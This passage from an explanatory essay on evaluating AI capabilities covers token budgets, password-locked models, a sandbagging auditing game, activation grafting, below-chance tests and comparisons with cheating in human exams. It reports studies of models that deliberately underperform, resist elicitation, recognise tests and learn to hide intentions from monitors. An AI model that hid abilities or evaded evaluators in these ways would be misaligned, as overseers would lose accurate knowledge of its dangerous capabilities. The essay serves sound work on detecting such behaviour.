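| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
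| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. When models could resubmit, they got credit if any of their answers was correct, and in half of the runs they were told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback is realistic for a task like breaking into a computer, because the attacker knows when an attack has worked. A patient asking for medical advice can't check which answer is right, so a correct second answer followed by a wrong third one is of little help.

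Even without feedback, repeated attempts can greatly raise a score. If a model solves a task in 20% of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Both figures are correct, but 89% is the success rate for someone who can make ten attempts and recognise a success.

Limits on tokens also distort time horizons, because long tasks generally need more tokens and so reach the limit first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. AISI estimated that leading models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. For models from the past year, estimated progress was about 60% faster at the larger budget.

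A spending cap can change which model looks best. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's runs ended early because they hit the cap. The model did poorly on small budgets because its tokens were expensive, but it could get the best results with a large enough budget.

However, a model that runs out of tokens might not have done better with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the limit on about 81% of the Cybench hacking tasks it failed, yet raising the simulated limit made almost no difference to its score. It seems to have been using tokens without making progress. But the simulation could count only successes from the original runs, so it can't rule out that the model would have solved more tasks with a budget above the real limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets raised scores on Cybench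 but didn't meaningfully improve them on a test of defensive security work. An evaluator therefore has to raise the budget until the score stops rising, and even then another tool or prompt might raise it further.

### Models with a password

All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well. To study models that aren't, researchers need cases where they know which ability is hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues created such cases by training password-locked models, which perform well only if the prompt contains a password.

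Researchers start with a strong model and a much weaker one. They train the strong model on ordinary prompts paired with answers like the weak model's, and on prompts containing a password paired with strong answers. The strong model then imitates the weak one unless the prompt contains the password. A researcher who knows the password can measure the hidden ability directly, then check how much of it someone without the password can recover.

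Further training often recovered most of the ability. On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, one good demonstration was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter gives a model much less to learn from than a page of code. Demonstrations by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. This seriously limits tests of dangerous abilities, because a model may someday have skills that no available person or model can demonstrate.

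### The auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could identify password-locked models among honest ones. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers, and each had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password. A blue team of similar size didn't know how many sandbaggers there were and had to state its confidence that each model was a sandbagger. To count as correct, that confidence had to be at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model.

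The red team also gave some models odd behaviors to mislead the blue team. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models.

| Model | What it was | Confidence that it was sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
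| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages while reasoning | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look bigger | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

In the first phase, the blue team classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. In an earlier, easier practice game, the blue team caught one of two simpler sandbaggers by reading transcripts. It flagged no honest models, probably because they had no misleading habits.

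Those habits don't explain the auditors' mistake about Yew. Yew was an exact copy of a small model they were using as a trustworthy comparison, apart from extra layers that did nothing. They expected more from an apparently larger model, so when Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, they wrongly concluded that it was hiding an ability it didn't have. An AI tool made a similar mistake about Baobab when it treated a score of 49.9% as possible evidence that the model was aiming for the middle, although an honest model could easily score about 50%.

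Prompting also misled the auditors, because even irrelevant prompts, including Bible verses, sometimes raised honest models' scores. The auditors had expected unusual prompts to help only a sandbagger. Probes gave a better clue. These are simple classifiers that the auditors had trained to recognise deception in a model's internal activity, and they gave Cedar high deception scores on many tests. But double negatives also raised the probes' scores, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its mind.

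In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single transcript of a stronger model solving one task from the test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly identified it as a sandbagger. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. Training Oak on other tasks had no effect, so they lowered their confidence that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. When Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on a hacking transcript after the game, its score rose by 35 points. A single demonstration fully recovered the hidden ability in both sandbaggers.

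Five models are too few to estimate an error rate precisely. Somebody tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time, and at most two right half the time. Taylor and colleagues also think the winning rule led the blue team to exaggerate its confidence. But the game does show convincingly that a model can underperform without leaving signs that experienced auditors recognise.

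### Why recovery is easier than detection

Recovery succeeds if every model ends up performing at its full ability. Detection also requires explaining why a score rose, and honest models sometimes improved too. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, so the blue team kept suspecting it. The trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a reasoning test. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because their opponent always replied the same way and they could copy the demonstrated moves.

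Suppose that training raises the scores of 95% of sandbaggers and 20% of honest models by at least 10 points, and that one model in 50 sandbags (all invented figures). Only about 9% of the models that improve this much would be sandbaggers. An evaluator can still use the higher scores to judge how dangerous the models could be, but the improvement alone is very weak evidence for accusing a developer of hiding something.

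But the gain in a model's score after training may overstate the ability it was hiding. Oak gained 35 points from training on the demonstration and only 13 from its password, so training probably taught it something about the test as well as unlocking hidden ability. The blue team also kept the stage of training with the highest score, which tends to exaggerate the gains slightly even in honest models. The score after training is the right one for judging the risk of misuse by people who can train the model themselves, but it may be too high for a model that users can reach only through a chatbot.

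The demonstration also has to come from the right kind of task. Cedar, which sandbagged on most tests, gained 17 points on hacking tasks after seeing one solved science question. Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, did not improve on hacking after seeing demonstrations of other tasks. If nobody can write a good demonstration, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This works only if they can recognise a good answer and the model sometimes produces one. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted reinforcement learning in biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on related tasks.

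### Changing a model's internal activity

Some newer methods recover hidden ability without training the model. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recorded these activations when a locked model had its password and when it didn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, in the space of possible activations. In a few layers, they then replaced an activation h with

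h − (h·v)v + t*v,

where v has length 1 and t* is the average position along v when the model answers honestly. The method changes only this position and leaves the rest of h alone.

In one small model, the position was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the position reached about +31, roughly 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, then rose steeply. This explains why a simpler method, setting the position to zero, recovered only about a third of this model's hidden performance.

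Le and colleagues measured the share of the gap that each method closed. If a model scores 90% with its password and 10% without it, and grafting raises the 10% to 86%, grafting has closed 76 of the 80 points, or 95%. Across eleven locked models answering multiple-choice questions, grafting closed 94% to 101% of the gap on average, about as much as further training. Two to five pairs of honest and withheld answers were enough to find the direction. The pairs didn't have to cover the dangerous subject, since a direction found with school science questions also recovered hidden answers about hazardous biology.

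An evaluator rarely has what this method needs. She must be able to read and change the model's activations, which an outside evaluator often can't do. She also needs examples of honest behaviour, which here came from using the password. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28% on the hazardous subjects. When Le and colleagues instead found the direction in models they had only told to answer wrongly, it recovered almost nothing from models with a trained lock. Grafting and ordinary further training both failed on a model with a stronger defence, which rerouted the model's activity each time it ran.

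*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. Attention heads are components that carry information between parts of a text. The researchers switched off the heads whose links to similar heads weakened most when a model was sandbagging. In four models, this recovered more ability than switching off random heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models were answering honestly. But this method also requires examples of the same model answering honestly and sandbagging, which are used to choose the heads.

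### Scoring below chance

Clinical psychologists have a test for feigned incapacity that doesn't require access to anyone's internal activity. Suppose a patient who claims to have lost his memory sees 50 pictures. The psychologist then shows him 50 pairs and asks which picture in each pair he saw before. Someone who remembers nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. The probability of getting 15 or fewer is

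[C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,15)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0033,

where C(50,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k answers right. If this patient gets only 15 right, guessing is therefore a poor explanation, with a probability of about 0.3%. He probably recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chose the other one, which means that he had to know the answers to score so badly.

A score near chance doesn't rule out faking. If he fakes more carefully and gets 22 right, the result is unremarkable, because about a quarter of people who guess would score that low or lower. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, notes that below-chance scores are rare even among people who are faking, so psychologists combine several tests. Like chess officials, they also have to allow for the number of people they examine.

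Cacioli tried the idea on three small language models, telling them to underperform on 500 questions in each of four subjects. Each question had ten options, so chance was 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, obeyed it by favouring certain answer positions, and chose option E or F in 58% of its answers.

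The two models that ignored the instruction to "deliberately underperform" could avoid correct answers. When Cacioli asked them to choose the option *least* likely to be correct, their accuracy fell as low as 2.4%. They seem not to have interpreted the original instruction as asking them to find the right answer and avoid it. Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed above 10% even when asked for the least likely option, so it may not have been able to avoid correct answers reliably.

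*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) repeated the experiment with the options rotated, in case the questions themselves had made E and F attractive. Llama-3-8B still chose E about half the time. It was right on 72.1% of the questions whose correct answer was at E and 4.3% of those where it was at A. Its accuracy when answering honestly was 38.0%, so when prompted to do badly it did much better than usual on the questions with the answer at E.

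This can also mislead evaluators who use the below-chance test. An evaluator who looked only at questions whose correct answer was A would find 4.3% accuracy, well below chance, and might conclude that the model knew the answers and avoided them, when it was mostly choosing a different letter. Evaluators can prevent this mistake by spreading the correct answers evenly across the positions.

Cacioli suggests looking for a sudden preference for certain positions as a sign of sandbagging. This check would be easy to run, but only one model showed the pattern, and nobody knows how often models that aren't sandbagging develop such a preference under other unusual prompts. A model that imitates a weaker one as well as Cedar did could probably avoid both signs, because it would give the weaker model's answers.

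### How realistic these cases are

How closely these models resemble real sandbaggers depends on why a real one would underperform. A dishonest developer who wanted a model to fail a safety test could train it much as the red team trained Cedar. The auditing game is fairly realistic here, except that a developer could spend far more than a small research team. The developer could also use a defence like the one that defeated grafting.

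A model might also underperform because of its own goals, for example to avoid restrictions on its use. It would have to recognise the test, decide which abilities to hide and work out how badly to do. Locked models do none of this, because they have been trained to perform well or badly automatically, depending on a cue in the prompt. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that sandbags deliberately could be easier to catch, since it might have to plan in written reasoning that evaluators can read. Its hidden abilities could also be harder to elicit, because it might notice the attempt and adapt. A result such as full recovery from one demonstration may therefore not hold for such a model.

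Some evidence suggests that current models have part of what they would need to hide a dangerous ability in a safety test. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports AISI's finding that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to. Niyigaba and colleagues cite an experiment by Meinke and others in which models deliberately underperformed without explicit instruction, although the researchers had designed the situation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. None of this shows that a model has hidden a dangerous ability in a real safety test, and a model that did so successfully would leave little evidence.

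Le and colleagues came somewhat closer to a natural case. They rewarded a model for answering wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, varied the wording of that cue, and used no password. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap in three families of models when the answer was a single letter. But in one version of the training, the model wrote its answers freely, and grafting failed in three of four runs, although it did not damage the model's prose. Most tests of dangerous abilities require long answers or many actions, so this failure may be more relevant to them than the multiple-choice successes.

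Models could also learn to underperform by accident. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppresses it. Such a model would have no plan to underperform that anyone could read. It would also have no reason to resist further training, so training it on a good demonstration would probably restore the ability. The developer may believe the knowledge is gone, and will discover that it remains only if somebody tries to recover it.

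## Whether the lessons of human exams apply to AI systems

Examiners and AI evaluators both look at what a performer produced on one occasion and try to infer what it can do in general. The evidence about cheating students and misleading AI scores suggests an argument in five steps:

1. A score describes a performer under stated conditions, not the performer alone.
2. Output can't identify its source once different sources produce similar output.
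3. Controlling the conditions of a test therefore works better than inspecting the results.
4. Success shows ability only if the tester has excluded outside help, and failure shows inability only if the tester has established full effort.
5. So claims about ability, human or artificial, need evidence about conditions and effort as well as scores.

The conclusion is right, but steps 3 and 4 are too strong, and the argument leaves out a kind of evidence that is often needed for AI systems.

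### Tao's altered Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students. The mathematician Terence Tao responded with a general warning against treating the capability of AI as a single quantity, because it can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help a system gets and on how people report its results.

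He made the point by imagining changes to the human contest. Normally, each country sends six students, who work alone with pen and paper on three problems a day, for four and a half hours on each of two days. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a commentary that reprints his remarks, Tao imagined a team leader who could:

- give the students several days for each problem
- rewrite the problems in a form they find easier
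- allow calculators, proof software, textbooks or the internet
- let all six work on a problem together
- steer them towards promising approaches
- submit only the best of their six solutions
- withdraw quietly if none of the solutions is good enough.

The students would still produce every solution, but Tao thinks a team that might not always reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold under some of the altered rules.

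Selecting the best solution is enough to produce a change of that size. Suppose that each student has a 30% chance of solving any given problem, independently of the others. A gold medal in 2025 required 35 of 42 points, or five complete solutions out of six. One student working alone would have about a 1% chance of gold. If the leader can recognise a correct solution and submits the best of six attempts, the chance of solving each problem rises to 88% and the chance of gold to 85%, although no student has become better at mathematics.

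Quiet withdrawals distort the public record. If ten companies each had a 10% chance of gold and only the winners announced their results, there would be a 65% chance of at least one gold, and the public would not hear about any failures.

Some of Tao's changes resemble what AI companies do. Google's system explored several solutions in parallel, and Google had given it good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* compares generating many solutions and choosing the best to students pooling their work. The commentary that reprints Tao's remarks argues that parallel work is fair because AI systems can do it in practice. It adds that nearly all high school students would still score zero with most of Tao's help. This is a good reply for somebody who wants to know what the system can do for them, but comparing two companies' models,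 or a model with a student, requires knowing how much help each one had.

The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) argues that somebody outside the AI companies should set the conditions and publish them. At the 2026 contest, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported full marks, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The conditions were closer to what the post recommends. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit, and Xiaohongshu said that the rules banned human intervention. None of the reported rules limits how many solutions a system may draft in parallel.

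### People with their tools

Abilities persist when conditions change, but this doesn't refute the first step, which is about scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She can't serve at that moment, but she still has the general ability to serve, which is usually what an examiner wants to know about. She would score zero on a serving test that day, and anyone who didn't know about the missing racquet would wrongly conclude that she lacked the general ability.

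A more serious objection is that the right thing to assess may be what a person can do with AI tools. The encyclopedia distinguishes narrow abilities, which people have because of their internal makeup, from wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. Unaided performance is mostly evidence of narrow ability, but an employer whose staff always have an AI assistant may care only about wide ability.

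In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) address a similar question about where an AI model ends and the software around it begins. They suggest treating a piece of that software as part of the model to the extent that evaluators keep it the same in every test. For people, this would mean assessing an accountant together with her spreadsheet if she will never work without it.

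That is a good case for letting job applicants use AI, but the combined score can hide what the person contributes. Anthropic had this problem with its hiring test. Suppose an AI system scores 80 on a task by itself. Ruth scores 60 alone and 85 with the system, while Carl scores 20 alone and 80 with it. Their combined scores differ by only five points, and Carl's is no better than the system's own. If the job is exactly like the test, Ruth's ability may be worth only those five points to the employer. But if the job includes tasks on which the AI fails, her advantage could be much larger.

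The combined score also goes out of date when the AI company releases a new model. Next year's system might score 95 alone, and then neither Ruth's result nor Carl's would show how well they would do with it. By Harding and Sharadin's rule, a tool that changes every few months is hardly part of the person. So testing people with their tools makes sense for a particular job where the tool is stable, but a degree that employers will rely on for decades should include some unaided work. An assessor can also give candidates tasks that the AI is known to get wrong and see whether they notice the errors.

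### Different sources, same answers

An examiner may ask whether a student or a chatbot wrote an essay. The similar question for an AI system is whether it worked out an answer, remembered it or found it online. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who separates Ming vases from forgeries as accurately as an expert, but only because he has memorised the label of every vase in the test. In their AI example, someone tells a model to reply "57" to every question, then asks it for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition.

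But sources that agree on one set of questions may differ on another, so an examiner can show Kevin vases he has never seen, and an evaluator can ask the model for 23 + 35. The second step limits a teacher much more than an AI evaluator, because telling similar sources apart takes many samples. A teacher may have one essay, while an evaluator can collect thousands of answers from identical copies of a model. Even thousands of answers don't help if the imitation is good enough, as Taylor and colleagues found with the sandbagging model that copied a weaker one.

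### The price of control

Supervision prevents some cheating without requiring anyone to prove who did what, which is the main reason to prefer it to inspecting finished work. The strongest objection is that a tightly controlled test may measure a skill nobody uses at work. Psychologists call the similarity between a test and real conditions ecological validity. A programming exam without documentation or a search engine has little of it, and its results may poorly predict how well somebody does the job.

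For AI systems, a gap between test results and real use can be a safety problem. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a system may perform much better in real use than in a controlled test, because the test was too narrow or because users find approaches that the evaluators didn't try. An artificial environment may also help a system recognise that it is in a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. Students always know when they are sitting an exam, and this usually makes them try harder. An AI system that knows it is being tested might instead hide an ability, or behave better than it would in real use.

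A carefully controlled comparison between people and AI systems can still be unfair. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experiment by Lakretz and others in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in long, nested sentences. The people received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen.

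Testers also need to check whether their controls worked. CAISI's reviewers had to read the transcripts to learn that models were finding published solutions. A better version of the third step would be for testers to block the help their claim excludes, keep other conditions as realistic as they can, and then check the results for leaks.

### Success and failure as evidence

A student may pass an exam by cheating, or panic and fail despite having the ability it tests. Millière and Rathkopf use these examples to argue that researchers should be equally careful about inferring ability from success and inferring inability from failure. They think language model researchers mostly worry about the first. But success is stronger evidence than failure. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a success "conclusively establishes" that a system can do at least that much, while no failure sets a limit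 on what it can do. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software weaknesses. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

A single success does not conclusively show ability, even if nobody helped. Somebody can roll a six with a fair die without having any control over the result. Help makes the problem much worse, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators can still address the usual explanations for a misleading success by blocking help, using new questions and repeating the test.

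Repeated success shows that a system is usually right, but it doesn't show that the system is always right. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, explain that evaluators can estimate a system's average success rate from random questions without knowing how it works. However, they prove that for some rule-like abilities no practical number of questions can certify perfect performance, because a system's errors may all be on questions nobody asked. If a system gets one addition in 100,000 wrong, it has about a 90% chance of making no errors on a random test of 10,000 additions.

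The possible explanations for a failure are harder to list completely. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) considers an AI agent that can't find a reward after it disappears behind an obstacle. The agent may not represent objects that are out of sight, or it may have a poor memory or navigate badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can't answer a psychological test in the required format, but may still give a higher probability to the correct ending of the test's story. The task may also be too hard to reveal much. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* notes that the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had five easy or medium problems and one "brutal" one. AI solved the five and failed the sixth, which showed only that its ability was somewhere in the wide gap between them.

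Repeated failures can at least put an upper bound on how often a system would succeed under the same conditions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calculates that after 128 failures and no success, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, recommend choosing the highest acceptable success rate in advance and testing whether the system's rate is below it. They found that several widely cited claims of absent capabilities rested on too few trials. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 attempts without a success. If the evaluator tests 20 abilities and applies the Bonferroni correction, each ability needs 597. These bounds apply only to the conditions tested, so even 10,000 failures with a broken tool would be almost no evidence of what the system could do with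 a working one.

Testers can never establish that an AI system has made its full effort, because somebody might always find a better prompt. If they required this before treating failure as evidence, no failure would ever count. In ordinary exams, testers can assume effort because candidates want to pass. A driving examiner who fails a learner doesn't wonder whether the learner was hiding her skill. Testers have serious reason to question effort when a low score could benefit someone, such as a patient seeking compensation or a developer who wants to release a dangerous model.

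The strength of the evidence from a failed test is also a matter of degree. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the test would reveal it in 90% of the models that have it. If the model fails, the probability that it has the ability falls to about 2%. If the test would reveal the ability only half the time, the probability falls to about 11%. The evaluator therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how often the test would reveal the ability, which is easier to get than proof that the model made its full effort.

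Barnett and Thiergart's practical standard for misuse by people is that evaluators must be better at drawing out dangerous abilities than the attackers they are worried about. They think current evaluations don't meet this standard. They also warn that a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator had found.

### Tests made for people

Evidence about conditions and effort may not be enough if the test was designed for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving an AI system a human psychological test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test designers choose and score questions according to how a particular human population answers them. Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that test takers with the same level of the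 trait have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to.

A model can look like a typical person on a personality test even if it ignores the questions. Suppose it answers 4 to every question on a scale from 1 to 5, and half of the questions are reverse-scored, so that a 4 counts as a 2. Its average is then 3. In one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, human averages ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 across the traits.

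Ability tests can have the same problem. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over puzzles in which a model continues a pattern of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and others replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which those models did badly without a tool for running code. A person can look back at the alphabet, so a low score could mean something different for a person than for a model.

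*Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) notes that people take medical board exams at the end of medical school, so passing usually implies years of training as well as correct answers. A model can pass the same exam without any of the practical experience that a hospital assumes a doctor has.

This objection is much stronger against claims about traits such as intelligence than against claims about particular tasks. If an agent can break into a well-defended network, the defenders don't need to know whether it shares a trait with human hackers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a general method for addition can add, even if people use a different method. But anyone who uses a test score to predict performance on other tasks needs evidence that the prediction works for AI systems, because evidence from people may not apply.

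In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that the tasks represent real dangers and that elicitation was adequate. Kane recommended something similar for human tests. This much justification would be excessive for a weekly quiz, but it is reasonable when a company is deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

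### Which methods carry over

People and AI systems give testers different opportunities.

| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a test | Candidates learn from the first attempt | Evaluators can run identical copies |
| Further training | Slow, and affects the candidate's life | Quick, and can be done on a copy |
| Internal inspection | Not available to examiners | Possible with enough access, but hard to interpret |
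| Identity | Stable, and easy to check in person | One name may cover several versions and settings |
| Deterrence | Penalties can affect a career | No clear equivalent for a fixed model |
| Later questioning | Teachers can question the same person for years | Accounts of earlier runs are unreliable |
| Knowing it is a test | Expected, and usually increases effort | May change the behaviour being measured |

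Several methods used in human exams have close counterparts in AI evaluation. Evaluators can seal off a test environment as invigilators control a room, and private tasks serve the same purpose as unseen exam questions. Tasks that a model can pass only by cheating resemble the traps that examiners plant. Evaluators also investigate suspiciously high scores, as chess officials do. A transcript is the counterpart of a process record such as a keystroke log, and it is often better evidence because a complete transcript records each time an agent used a tool to look something up. A keystroke log can't show whether typed words came from a chatbot.

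Oral questioning applies less well to AI systems. Models' accounts of their own runs were unreliable in AISI's tests, so changing the task and running another copy is usually better. Evaluators can also train a copy on one good demonstration, which recovered the hidden abilities in the auditing game. This method doesn't work for people, because training Carl until he could write the essay wouldn't show whether he could have written it before.

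Deterrence is the hardest method to transfer. Carl may decide not to cheat because he could lose his degree if a random check caught him. A developer can penalise a model for cheating during training, but the model may learn to avoid detection instead of not to cheat. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its model against its written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to conceal its intentions. METR also says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.
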